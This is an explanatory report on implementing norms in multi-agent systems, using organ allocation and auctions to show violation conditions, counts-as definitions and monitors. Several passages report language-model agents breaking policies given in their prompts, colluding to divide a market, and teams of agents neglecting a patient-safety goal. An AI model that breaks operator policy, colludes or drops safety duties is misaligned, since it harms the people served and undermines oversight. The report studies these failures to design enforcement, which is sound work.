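# Turning norms into checkable implementations in agent systems

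## What a norm says and what a running system needs

A multi-agent system is software in which several programs, called agents, act somewhat independently. The agents often belong to different owners, as the bidders in an electronic auction do, so no single designer controls how they all behave. Researchers who build such systems therefore govern them by norms, an idea borrowed from human society. A norm, such as "A winning bidder must pay", is a statement that an agent, or anyone in a given role, is obliged, permitted or forbidden to do something or to bring about some state of affairs.

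Writing that sentence into a specification has no effect on the auction unless some component identifies the winner, detects that the money has not arrived, and acts on it. A norm implementation is the norm plus everything a system needs to tell when the norm applies, when an agent has broken it, and what to do then. Turning a norm into an implementation is harder than it looks, and researchers on electronic institutions worked out most of the reasons in the 2000s.

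### Agents, roles, institutions and protocols

The agents of that period were mostly hand-written programs that exchanged formal messages. Today a language model usually decides what an agent does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model determines at run time which actions to take, in what order and how many. This change makes only a limited difference to norms, because a norm governs what an agent does, not how it decides to do it.

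Agents enter a system in roles, such as buyer, seller or allocator of organs. Norms usually attach to the role, so they bind whichever agent fills it. Some roles exclude each other. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of a trader who closes deals and may never also settle them, and a milder example of a buyer who may not be a seller at the same time.

The institution is the shared software environment that sets and upholds the norms for agents that other people built and that it cannot inspect. De Vos describes it as a set of rules that classes some, but not necessarily all, of an agent's actions as correct or incorrect, and that keeps a record. For example, much of what a bidder does falls outside the auction house's rules.

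A protocol is a fixed procedure of steps or messages that agents follow to reach a goal. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, describe protocols in ISLANDER, a formal language for specifying institutions. Agents meet in "scenes", and each scene's protocol is a directed graph. The nodes are the states of the conversation, and the arrows are labelled with the messages that move it from one state to the next. A message is forbidden if no arrow leaving the current state is labelled with it. In De Vos's example of an organ and tissue exchange, a hospital's agent first requests admission, the reception room accepts or refuses, and an admitted agent can then file a petition.

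### Obliged, permitted, forbidden

Norm languages take their three operators from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues supply an example of each:

- `OBLIGED((allocator DO assign(heart, recipient)) BEFORE (time(done(extraction(heart, donor))) + 6hours))`. The allocator must assign a heart within six hours of its extraction from the donor.
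- `PERMITTED((user DO appoint(regular_user)) IF (access_level(user, register, 'full control')))`. A user with full control of a police register may appoint regular users.
- `FORBIDDEN(buyer, account(buyer, A) ∧ A < 0)`. A buyer's account may not fall below zero.

The rule about the account forbids a state, while the other two concern actions. Each of them has the four parts that, according to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright required of a complete prescription: who is to act, what the action is, in what circumstances, and in which mood (must, may or must not).

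Whether a norm permits or forbids an action does not determine whether an agent can perform it. Andrighetto and colleagues retell the case of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a believer to an outsider unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, he may be reprimanded, but the marriage is still valid. Software can likewise carry out a forbidden action, as when a database accepts an entry that violates a norm.

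The running example from here on comes from organ allocation. An allocator may not assign an organ to a recipient before it has ensured that the two are compatible. In the notation above, lightly tidied:

`FORBIDDEN((allocator DO assign(organ, recipient)) IF NOT(allocator DONE ensure_compatibility(organ, recipient)))`

This norm is easier than most, since allocation software may well contain actions with both names. But the formula specifies almost nothing about how a system should uphold it.

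### Declarative and operational meaning

The declarative meaning of a norm is how it distinguishes ideal states and actions from those that are not ideal. Its operational meaning is what a system does about that distinction. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues argue in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that norms are hard to implement because a declarative norm defines what is legal and illegal, but not how a system brings about legal behaviour or prevents illegal behaviour.

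More exact logic does not close the gap. In a talk of May 2005, Vázquez-Salceda (2005), in *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, used a reduction by the logician John-Jules Meyer from deontic logic to dynamic logic, which deals with what holds after an action. In dynamic logic `[a]φ` means that φ is true after every execution of `a`. The running example then becomes

`[assign(organ, recipient)] done(ensure_compatibility(organ, recipient))`

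or, in words, whenever an assignment has taken place, the compatibility check has taken place too. Every run of the allocation software either satisfies this formula or fails to, so the meaning is precise. But no part of it is an instruction to look. The talk treats a norm for auctions in a similar way, that buyers pay before they leave:

`¬done(pay(goods, seller, price)) → [exit(buyer)] V(fine(buyer))`

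Here V marks the state after the buyer's exit as a violation that carries a fine. The formula now includes the fine, but someone still has to collect it.

In the position paper behind the talk, Vázquez-Salceda sorts the research of the time into two camps. One camp wrote norms directly as low-level policies and procedures, which were easy to run but hard to check against the original regulations and almost impossible to maintain when the regulations changed. The other camp wrote norms in deontic logic, close to the wording of the law. This made them easier to verify, but the logics were computationally hard and the formulas did not specify how a particular organisation should interpret them. Ordinary software practice was no better, because designers treated regulations as one more set of requirements at the analysis stage. The running system then reflected the norm only through a chain of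 design decisions, so a change in the law meant going through all the code again.

### The missing action

The gap is widest where the norm contains a word that the software lacks. The talk takes a regulation on transplants: "It is forbidden to discriminate potential recipients of an organ based on their age". Its formal version is

`F(discriminate(x, y, age))`

where F stands for "forbidden" and x and y are two candidates for the organ. The formula is a fair rendering of the regulation. Yet the procedure for allocating organs, as Vázquez-Salceda points out, does not contain an action "discriminate". According to the paper, the semantics of the formula come down to the demand that this action should not occur, and it is very unlikely that any agent in the organisation has such an action available.

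Suppose an allocator sorts the waiting list by date of birth and offers every organ to the youngest candidate. Its log shows a query, a sort and an assignment. A program that searches the log for "discriminate" will never find a match, so the norm holds trivially and the program reports full compliance.

Lawmakers choose abstract words on purpose, so that one text covers many cases and stays in force for a long time. Vázquez-Salceda cites the Spanish rule that a living donor "should consent" to the donation. Because the rule does not define consent, the authorities can start accepting electronically signed documents without amending the law. But a programmer cannot implement such abstract terms until somebody decides which recorded facts count as consent, or as discrimination.

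Even where the vocabulary matches, as in the running example, the system still has no way to detect a breach. The norm doesn't specify which component watches for assignments, how that component learns whether a compatibility check took place, or whether it must look before the assignment goes through or may look afterwards. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues (2007), in *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior*, find these gaps in their own machine-readable norm language. In its declarative form, the language has no means of detecting when a norm becomes active or lapses, managing violations or responding to them, so they attach further parts to each norm.

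In an open system, an institution cannot ensure that agents never want to do what is forbidden, because it did not write them. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum treat the agents as black boxes whose internal state the institution can neither observe nor control, so it cannot keep a forbidden action out of an agent's goals or add an obligatory one to its intentions. Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. A system can sometimes block an action, but Andrighetto and colleagues note that it can prevent the breach of an obligation only by forcing the agent to act, and an autonomous agent makes its own decisions. The institution can therefore rely only on the agent's observable behaviour.

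This assumption is still relevant to language models, even though many of them now write out their reasoning in plain text. In the simulations of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a small language model checks reports that an agent has broken a norm. The model receives the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of activity and the reporter's stated reason. The experimenters withheld the accused agent's private reasoning because a real enforcement system would plausibly see only outward actions.

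### Abstract, concrete and procedural norms

The distance from a statute to a running program is too great for a single step. Vázquez-Salceda observed that most approaches spoke of "norms" while working at completely different levels of abstraction, and distinguished three. De Vos still teaches much the same division. Abstract norms express what ought or ought not to be. Concrete norms deal with actions or changes of state under particular conditions. Procedural norms, which are the protocols, are sequences of actions that typically ensure compliance with the norms above them if agents follow them. (Proving that they do is a separate task.)

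Organ allocation shows how a norm moves from the abstract level to the concrete and then the procedural. At the abstract level, Spanish law obliges the National Transplant Organization (ONT) to provide for an appropriate distribution of organs, written as `OBLIGED(ONT, appropriate(distribution))`. No program can test for "appropriate". At the concrete level, the word becomes two duties, to ensure the organ's quality and to ensure its compatibility with the recipient, both before anyone assigns it. At the procedural level, these duties become a flow of steps in which `ensure_quality` and `ensure_compatibility` come before `assign`. The running example is therefore a concrete norm derived from an abstract one, and somebody had to decide that "appropriate" includes compatibility in the Spanish health system.

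The links between the levels are worth keeping after the design is finished, and Vázquez-Salceda gives two reasons. If a regulation changes, a designer can follow the links down to the procedures it affects. An agent in a situation the protocol does not cover can follow them up to the norm behind the protocol and adapt its behaviour to that norm.

### Two perspectives on implementation

Implementing norms has meant two different things. From the agent's perspective, it means building norms into an agent's reasoning, so that the agent can recognise when a norm applies to it and weigh that norm against its own goals. From the institution's perspective, it means building an environment that stays safe however the agents reason.

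Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues (2007) argue that an institution cannot rely on its agents to understand norms and judge their own conduct by them. Such agents would be desirable, but in an open system nobody can assume that every agent is capable of this. Even trusted agents need monitoring, since an agent with no bad intent may fail to notice that a norm applies. An institution whose agents mostly comply has fewer breaches to deal with, so norm-aware agents are still useful, but the safeguards must not depend on them.

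The rest of this report is about the institution's side. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of work on that side. It places a checker between a language model and its tools, the functions through which the model changes an order or issues a refund. The checker compares each proposed call with a formal policy before it reaches the tool. The guarantee covers the point of execution, not the model's reasoning. It holds whatever the model intends, as long as every consequential call passes through the checker and the checker's information about the world is accurate.

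### A policy in a prompt

Many operators of language-model agents stop well short of that. They put a written policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with its task, and leave compliance to the model. The agent may well follow the norm, but in the terms used above, the operator has only stated the norm, not implemented it. Kaptein and colleagues accept that an agent told never to email customer data without approval is less likely to do so. But no mechanism stops the email if the agent tries to send it.

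How often agents break such a policy depends on the agent and on how breaches are counted. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark in which the agent must follow a company policy. Of the 353 tool calls that would change a booking or other stored data, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy clauses the researchers had encoded. Under a more permissive reading of the clause on asking the customer for confirmation, the share drops to 36.8%. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, at 86.9%. Sankar and colleagues ran five other models on the same benchmark and found far fewer breaches, at least 33 calls in 28 conversations. They used their own encoding of the policy and counted only forbidden calls that had executed and changed something. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable, and neither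 is a general rate of disobedience. In both experiments, though, agents that had been given the policy broke it, and nothing in the unguarded system stopped them.

A market experiment separates stating a norm from enforcing it more cleanly. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. In this setting, such agents tend to divide the market between them instead of competing. Each condition had 90 runs. With no governance, severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs, and a written prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, an institution used public market outcomes as evidence of collusion and applied sanctions it had announced beforehand, without rewriting the firms' decisions. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Part of the drop must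 come from the sanctions making collusion less attractive, so the experiment does not show what detection alone would achieve.

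## Turning the words of a norm into recorded facts

The institution in the market experiment could punish collusion only because someone had already decided which market outcomes counted as collusion. Every norm implementation needs such decisions. A monitor, the component that observes events and checks them for breaches, works from a log of assignments, signatures and times of day. The log has no entry for "consent" or "discrimination" until a designer defines one.

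### Five kinds of abstraction

Vázquez-Salceda defines a norm as abstract if it uses concepts that the organisation's ontology does not fully describe. The ontology is the system's vocabulary for the things, properties and actions it can represent, and the relations between them. The same norm can therefore be abstract for one system and concrete for another. A norm can be abstract in five ways.

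- It may refer to an abstract action. A living donor "should consent" to a donation, but the software has no action called consenting. The remedy is a list of concrete actions that amount to it.
- It may contain a vague term. ONT, the Spanish transplant organisation, must ensure an "appropriate" distribution of organs. Here the designer replaces the adjective with duties that a program can check.
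- It may leave out the time. The duty to ensure an appropriate distribution has no deadline, so there is no moment at which anybody has definitely broken it. Tying the duty to an event, such as the assignment of an organ, supplies one.
- It may leave out the agent or role. "It is forbidden to discriminate" has no subject, and the designer must attach it to a role whose actions the system records.
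- It may concern something the institution cannot control or verify. A donor may sign under threat, and no record of signatures will show the threat. The designer can look for an observable substitute, such as a doctor's note of a private interview, or hand the question to a person. (How far such substitutes go is a matter for the section on detection.)

One sentence can be abstract in several of these ways at once. The ban on age discrimination, for example, has an abstract action and specifies no time or agent.

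*Norm Contextualization*, by Jiang, Aldewereld and colleagues, fills two of the gaps by default. It defines a norm as a role, a deontic verb (may, must or must not), an action and a condition. If the role is missing, the norm binds all participants, and if the condition is missing, it holds at all times and in all places that the norm covers. These defaults keep the formal definition simple and are right for many prohibitions, but they are riskier for obligations. An obligation that holds at all times still has no point at which failure becomes final, and one that binds everyone may leave each agent waiting for another to act.

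### X counts as Y in context C

Rules that link recorded facts to the words of a norm have the general form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle gave in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). For example, a piece of printed paper counts as money in a certain state. Searle called such rules constitutive because they create the thing they describe, whereas regulative rules govern behaviour that would exist without them. In the early 1990s, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who worked on representing law in computers, made the related point that a legal system contains norms that define things as well as obligations and prohibitions.

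Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, put the idea to work for software. Their standard example comes from Spain's transplant rules, under which a donor's signature on form 32 counts as consent. They place facts on levels of abstractness and write a counts-as rule as

`□i A ⇝ □j B, where i < j`

If A holds at the concrete level i, then B holds at the more abstract level j, unless B would contradict something already established at level j. This condition allows for exceptions. For example, signing form 32 under threat does not count as consent. A later section explains how a system chooses between two conflicting rules.

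Counts-as rules can form chains, and Grossi and Dignum give an example from a hospital in Valencia. Before extracting an organ from a living donor, a Spanish hospital must ascertain that the donor is of legal age. A clerk cannot look this up directly, because "legal age" is a legal status. Under general Spanish law, being eighteen counts as being of legal age, but the hospital's files do not record a person's age either. In Valencia, an identity document that shows the donor's age counts as the donor being eighteen. The clerk checks the document, and the two rules together establish that the donor is of legal age. The hospital has to write only the second rule, because the first comes from general law.

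A 2005 paper by Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues, in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), gives counts-as rules a more exact meaning:

`C : X ⊑ Y` holds if and only if, for every model m in C, `I_m(X) ⊆ I_m(Y)`

A model is one complete way of sorting individual things under the available concepts, and `I_m(X)` is the set of things that fall under X in model m. A context is a set of such models. The formula therefore means that every X is a Y in all of the context's models, which differ only in details the context leaves open. Both terms must also have a meaning in the context. A counts-as rule is then an ordinary statement that every X is a Y, restricted to one context, so opposite rules can apply in two contexts without contradiction.

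The paper's main example concerns data about a person's race. European data protection law, as it then stood, let an organisation hold only the personal data relevant to its purpose, and it applied to both the Dutch police and ONT. In the formal version, both institutions also treat physical descriptions ("anthropometric properties") as relevant. For the police, race counts as an anthropometric property, so data about race are relevant and the police may store them. For ONT it does not, because Spanish law forbids the organisation to use racial information in allocating organs. A further clause makes racial data irrelevant unless race counts as an anthropometric property. Without this clause, a designer could declare that data about race count as data about blood type, which both institutions may hold.

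That loophole points to a limit of the whole method. Grossi and Dignum remark that signing a form seems a reasonable way to implement consent, while wearing a red hat does not, but their logic still allows a rule that wearing a red hat counts as consent. They hoped that richer descriptions of the concepts would eventually exclude such rules. Until then, the logic derives correct consequences from whatever definitions people give it, even bad ones.

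### Consent

The rule on consent is a good place to see what a definition has to do. In the notation of the previous section, lightly tidied, it becomes

`[transplant(hospital, organ, donor, recipient)] done(consent(donor))`

After every transplant, in other words, the donor has consented. Vázquez-Salceda's talk then defines consent within ONT:

`consent(donor) ≡ sign(donor, contract) ∪ carry(donor, will) ∪ tell(donor, family)`

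The symbol ∪ marks a choice between actions, so it is enough for the donor to sign a contract, carry a will or tell the family.

The next step is to find a record for each of the three. A signed contract leaves a document in the hospital's file. A will leaves no record in the system until somebody finds and scans it. A conversation with the family happens at home, and it is recorded only if a coordinator interviews the relatives and enters what they report. The log then contains a coordinator's entry about a relative's memory of what the donor said, and somebody must decide whether such an entry is good enough.

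Once the records are settled, the monitor can check each transplant in the log by looking for an earlier record of at least one of the three kinds.

The sign ≡ in this definition makes the list complete. An ordinary counts-as rule gives only a sufficient condition, so form 32 is enough for consent, but other things may be enough too. A monitor that has only the rule about form 32 can confirm consent but can never establish that consent was missing, which is the breach it is meant to detect. Somebody has to close the list by declaring that nothing else counts, and the closed list then has to be kept up to date. When the authorities begin to accept electronically signed documents, the monitor will report false violations until a designer adds those documents to the list.

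The list's content is also open to dispute. Two of its three entries fit a dead donor better than a living one, whom the hospital can simply ask, and a lawyer might well remove them for living donors. Grossi and Dignum's form 32 is a narrower reading of the same regulation. A donor who told her sister about the donation but signed nothing would have consented under the talk's definition, but not if form 32 were the only accepted evidence.

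### Appropriate distribution

The talk narrows the norm of "appropriate distribution" in stages until it reaches the two duties in the previous section, quality and compatibility.

The first stage turns an appropriate distribution, which is a state of affairs, into an action with a deadline:

`OBLIGED(ONT, ensure_appropriateness(organ, recipient) BEFORE do(assign(organ, recipient)))`

This supplies the missing time, but it also slightly changes what the norm covers. A "distribution" could mean how a whole year's organs are spread across regions and groups of patients, but the new formula concerns one organ and one recipient. A year in which every assignment was appropriate but nearly all the organs went to one city would satisfy it.

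The second stage brings in the context, the Spanish National Health System, where ensuring appropriateness means ensuring both quality and compatibility. An assignment that lacks either check breaks the norm, whereas any one of the ways of consenting was enough. In one version of the example, the duty also moves from ONT to CARREL, the agent system that handles the assignments. Unlike a public body, a software agent can appear in a log as the sender of a message.

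The last stage links the duties to events. On AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions, agents act by sending messages, so the recorded fact is a message such as `quality_ensured(organ)`. This message is an agent's report that the organ is sound. The log does not include the laboratory test behind the report, and the institution must decide whose report it will accept.

The reading of "appropriate" depends on context. According to the AISB paper, Spanish law restricts ONT to clinical and geographical criteria, so even in Spain a designer could argue that the word should include distance. In another country with the same norm, the health authority might read it as also requiring that, among compatible candidates, the one who has waited longest comes first. If an allocator gives a sound kidney to a compatible patient who joined the list last week, passing over another who has waited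 four years, the assignment complies with the norm in Spain, on the definition above, but violates it in the other country.

Jiang and colleagues find the same effect in customs rules, where the certificate required for importing fruit from China might not count as the one required for textiles. Contexts can also meet inside one institution, such as Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several countries whose laws may define the same term differently. In that case, the AISB paper concludes, the designers have to agree on one precise meaning for use within the institution. The national laws cannot supply that meaning because they conflict.

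### Duties that belong to nobody in particular

An experiment with teams of language-model agents suggests that binding everyone to a norm that names no role can fail badly, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task either to a single agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder.

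One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to choose a compromise. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models and measured the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

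The teams chose worse compromises for the patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders who each leave it to others to help. Each coder was responsible for a module, but none was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Another model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers had not assigned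 the behaviours at random, so this association doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

They then tried several ways of assigning the duty, and the results bear directly on how to fill in a missing role. In one version, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and had to fix any problem, whichever module it came from. This stated the default of binding all participants about as plainly as a prompt can, and it did not close the gap. A rule that coders must escalate concerns to the manager did not close it either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well on three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with the team.

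The specification alone helped modestly but did not lead the agents to test more or find more problems. So making a norm's wording more exact and naming the agent who must act on it seem to be separate fixes, and the sepsis teams needed both.

The other tasks give weaker support. On a second programming task, a news recommender, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points and the combined arrangement was again the most reliable, but the three behaviours explained little of the difference. On ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap and most of the other models showed smaller ones. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead was enough to raise the team above the single agent. All the models came from one company, and the safety goals were aims within a task, not norms with sanctions. Still, the results are a good reason to give a duty to one role, along with the power to carry it out.

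### Discrimination by age

The ban on age discrimination is the hardest of the examples because it comes with no list of actions or duties. In a hypothetical year, 600 candidates wait for a kidney, 400 younger and 200 older. The allocation software ranks them by surgical risk and other clinical data but never reads their age. By the end of the year, 30% of the younger candidates and 15% of the older ones have received a kidney.

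| Candidates (invented) | Low surgical risk | High surgical risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 112 of 320 (35%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Older | 14 of 40 (35%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

A designer might define discrimination by the inputs to the ranking, so that an allocator discriminates if it uses a candidate's age or date of birth. Under this definition, the allocator in the previous section that sorted the waiting list by date of birth discriminates, but there is no violation here.

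Another designer might define discrimination by outcomes, so that an allocator discriminates if one age group receives organs at less than 80% of the other group's rate. In the same log, older candidates receive organs at half the rate of younger candidates, which is a violation by this definition.

A doctor might object that the comparison should be between medically similar patients. Among low-risk candidates, 35% of each age group received a kidney, and among high-risk candidates, 10% of each did. If discrimination means treating medically similar candidates differently because of their age, the violation disappears again. But high surgical risk is much more common among the older candidates here, and the lawmakers and doctors would disagree about whether it is a fair reason to pass them over or a way of counting age indirectly.

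All three definitions are consistent with the recorded facts but reflect different views of what the ban is for, so further study of the log cannot settle which is right. Choosing one is a normative decision, even if a programmer makes it while naming a database column. Whoever has the authority to interpret the regulation should make that decision, and the implementation should record who made it.

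The choice of definition also affects enforcement and data collection. The definition by inputs applies to a single assignment, so the monitor can identify the act and the agent responsible. The other two apply to a whole year's assignments. Each assignment may be acceptable on its own, so it is much less clear whom to sanction or what to repair. These two definitions also require the institution to store ages, so a system that omits age to satisfy the first definition cannot test the others. The problem is worse for race, because a monitor for racial disparities at ONT would need data that, according to the AISB paper, the organisation may not use in allocation.

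Vázquez-Salceda held that norms which define terms pose no real problem for implementation, because they go into the system's vocabulary. That seems right where the lawmaker has written the definition. One of the examples, a Dutch rule, lists the officials who can administer a criminal register, such as the regional police commander, and a programmer can copy that list. The regulation on age contains no such definition, so the programmer has to supply one.

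### Can anyone define the terms in advance?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt that any such definition could be complete. He argued that general words have an "open texture", with a core of settled cases surrounded by debatable ones. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every such object, so they cannot decide every case when they write the rule. Human institutions cope because they have judges, whose explicit task, as Grossi and Dignum note, is to interpret the law for specific situations. A monitor, however, must apply a definition written in advance, at the moment the event occurs.

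Part of the reply is that an institution needs far less than a complete definition. ONT needs to define consent only for the donations it handles, not for contract or criminal law. The AISB paper treats an electronic institution as a single context whose designers can fix the meaning of its terms before it opens.

The designers can also keep each definition traceable, as with the links between abstract and concrete norms in the previous section. The AISB paper recommends storing an explicit link for every term that an institution inherits from a wider context, as ONT inherits terms from the Spanish health system, Spanish law and European law. If a term's definition turns out to be wrong, the designers can then trace it to its source, and the definition's owner can revise it.

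This reply reduces Hart's problem but does not remove it. The first donor to consent by video message will appear in the log before anybody has revised the definition, and a monitor limited to "consent" and "no consent" will return a verdict that the definition does not support. A safer design adds the verdict "undecided" and names a person who must resolve such cases. That person's ruling can then become a new counts-as rule, much as a judge's decision becomes a precedent. The designers must also decide whether a new definition applies to old cases. If the monitor stores the version of the definition used for each verdict, a hospital that followed last year's rule does not become a violator merely because the rule has changed.

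## Writing the parts of a norm implementation

Once the words of a norm refer to recorded facts, a designer can write the norm in a form that software can process. At a 2004 workshop, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues presented one such form, which combines a small grammar for the norm itself with a five-part record for what the institution has to add. The record is still a good checklist, but its worked example on organ allocation contains a mistake that shows up when one runs the example on actual sequences of events.

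### The grammar

A norm in this language has three compulsory elements and two optional ones:

- an operator, which is `OBLIGED`, `PERMITTED` or `FORBIDDEN`
- an addressee, the agent or role that the norm binds
- a content, which is either a state of affairs or, after the word `DO`, an action
- optionally a deadline, after the word `BEFORE` or `AFTER`
- optionally a condition, after the word `IF`

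Lightly tidied, the general shape is

`OPERATOR(addressee, content [BEFORE | AFTER deadline] [IF condition])`

The rule that an allocator must assign a heart within six hours of its extraction has a deadline but no condition. The running example forbids an allocator to assign an organ before ensuring compatibility, so it has a condition but no deadline. Conditions are ordinary logical formulas with at least two extra operators for actions: `DONE` for finished actions and `RUNNING` for those under way.

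Whether a norm regulates a state or an action affects how much it covers. García-Camino, whose thesis bases its norm language on this grammar, contrasts forbidding Tom to smoke with forbidding Tom to bring it about that the air is polluted. The second norm would also cover a bonfire, but a monitor would have to measure the air and establish that Tom was the cause, whereas smoking is a single event.

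The grammar also allows norms about enforcing other norms. For example, `OBLIGED(ONT ENFORCE(FORBIDDEN(person DO sell(organ))))` obliges ONT to enforce the ban on selling organs. ONT breaks this norm if it ignores a sale, even if it never sells an organ itself.

### The five parts of the record

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose a norm description with at least five parts. The running example shows what goes wrong when each part is missing.

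- The norm condition is the formula in the grammar above. It determines when the norm becomes active and when an agent has satisfied it. Without it, the agents have no rule to read, and a designer has nothing to compare with the regulation when the regulation changes.
- The violation condition is a formula that should be true exactly when an agent has broken the norm. Without it, an enforcer that learns of an assignment has no test to apply.
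- The detection mechanism is the set of actions by which the system finds out whether a violation has occurred. Without it, the violation condition may be true for months while no component evaluates it.
- The sanction is a plan for punishing the violator, directly through a fine or expulsion, or indirectly through a loss of reputation. Without it, an allocator that saves time by skipping the compatibility check has every reason to skip it again.
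- The repairs are a plan for returning the system to an acceptable state. Without them, the hospital's board may reprimand the allocator while the organ travels on to a patient whose body will reject it.

Aldewereld and colleagues build the violation conditions into the platform and make the sanction and repair plans duties of enforcer agents, which the institution runs itself. In their example, when an agent smokes during a scene, an enforcer must deduct 50 from its credit. The institution can usually assume that its enforcers do their duty, because it designed them. Where it cannot, a further violation condition can flag any breach to which no enforcer responded. In theory, such chains can continue upwards, with one institution policing the enforcement in another.

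### Deriving the violation condition

For most norms, a designer can derive the violation condition from the norm condition by a fixed rule. Aldewereld and colleagues give such rules for norms about messages, the only actions on their platform. The version here extends these rules to states and makes the timing explicit.

| Type of norm | Formula | Violation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation | `OBLIGED(a DO A IF C)` | C has held for the whole reaction time, and a has not done A in that time |
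| Obligation with a deadline | `OBLIGED(a DO A BEFORE D)` | D has passed, and a did not do A before D |
| Prohibition of an action | `FORBIDDEN(a DO A)` | a has done A |
| Conditional prohibition of an action | `FORBIDDEN(a DO A IF C)` | a did A at a moment when C held |
| Prohibition of a state | `FORBIDDEN(a, P)` | P has held at some moment while the norm was active |
| Permission | `PERMITTED(a DO A)` | none |

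Timing matters most for obligations. The published rule marks an obligation with deadline D as violated if the agent has not sent the required message at any time before D. Suppose a surgeon removes a heart at noon, so the allocator has until six in the evening to assign it. At 12:01 the allocator has not yet assigned the heart, so the rule already marks a violation. To prevent this, the condition must also require that D has passed, or the system must evaluate it only at the deadline.

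When a norm prohibits a state, its implementation must account for the state ending. A buyer whose account falls below zero on Monday and recovers on Tuesday has broken the norm against overdrafts. But the formula `account < 0` is false on Tuesday, so a monitor that checks only the current balance will miss the violation. This is why the table uses "has held" instead of "holds".

Two types of obligation are missing from the table. An unconditional obligation to perform an action would require the agent to perform it all the time, which Aldewereld and colleagues dismiss as meaningless. An obligation to act *after* some moment can never be broken, because the agent can always do it later. They suggest adding a second deadline, usually the closing of the institution.

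A permission has no violation condition because the agent complies whether or not it uses the permission. For example, a user with full control of a police register may appoint regular users, but breaks no rule by appointing nobody. Anyone else who prevents the appointment may have broken an obligation not to interfere, but that obligation is a separate norm.

Still, most people would take the same sentence to mean that users without full control may not appoint anyone. This prohibition is violated when a user without full control appoints someone, but the formula for the permission doesn't include that condition. Designers therefore have to decide what holds for actions that no norm mentions. García-Camino describes one language that forbids every action without a permission and another that permits an action unless some commitment rules it out. García-Camino considers it less risky to permit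 only a set of safe actions, because a permissive default also allows risky actions that nobody foresaw.

### Activation, deactivation and reaction time

A conditional norm becomes active when its condition becomes true. An obligation ends when the agent has fulfilled it or when the condition no longer holds. For instance, the administrator of a police register must correct incorrect data. If a colleague corrects an entry first, the condition no longer holds and the administrator's obligation to correct that entry ends.

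The reaction time is the period between activation and violation, in which the agent can fulfil the obligation. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues point out that in theoretical treatments an agent must fulfil an obligation the instant it arises. No real agent can do this, because it needs time to notice the obligation and act. They place the violation at the end of the reaction time, whose length depends on the application. For example, a user who enters a suspect's data in the register must also enter the source, and a few minutes may be enough because the form is already open. The administrator may need days of inquiry to correct a wrong entry.

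Their own example of a violation condition leaves out the reaction time. For an obligation to bring about P if C, they describe the violation as the state in which C holds and P does not. But every obligation is in that state when it first takes effect, before the agent has had time to act. The record must therefore include the reaction time, either in the violation condition, as in the table, or in the mechanism that decides when to evaluate that condition.

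A prohibition of an action needs no reaction time, because the agent complies by doing nothing. A prohibition of a state sometimes needs it, because the state may already hold when the prohibition takes effect. If an auction house introduces its rule against overdrafts when some buyers are already overdrawn, those buyers will need time to pay in money.

García-Camino's main objection is that the grammar can express when a norm begins but not when it ends. In particular, it doesn't specify whether an obligation survives its deadline. A winning bidder who misses the payment date still owes the money, but an allocator that misses the six-hour limit for a heart should probably not assign it in the seventh hour, when the heart may no longer be usable. Both norms have the same form in the grammar, so the designer has to state the difference elsewhere.

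### The organ record and three histories

The complete record that Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give for the running example looks like this, with `check` standing for `ensure_compatibility(organ, recipient)` and `assign` for `assign(organ, recipient)`:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm condition | `FORBIDDEN(allocator DO assign) IF NOT(allocator DONE check)` |
| Violation condition | `NOT done(check) AND done(assign)` |
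| Detection mechanism | raise an alarm when `assign` is starting; see whether `done(check)` holds |
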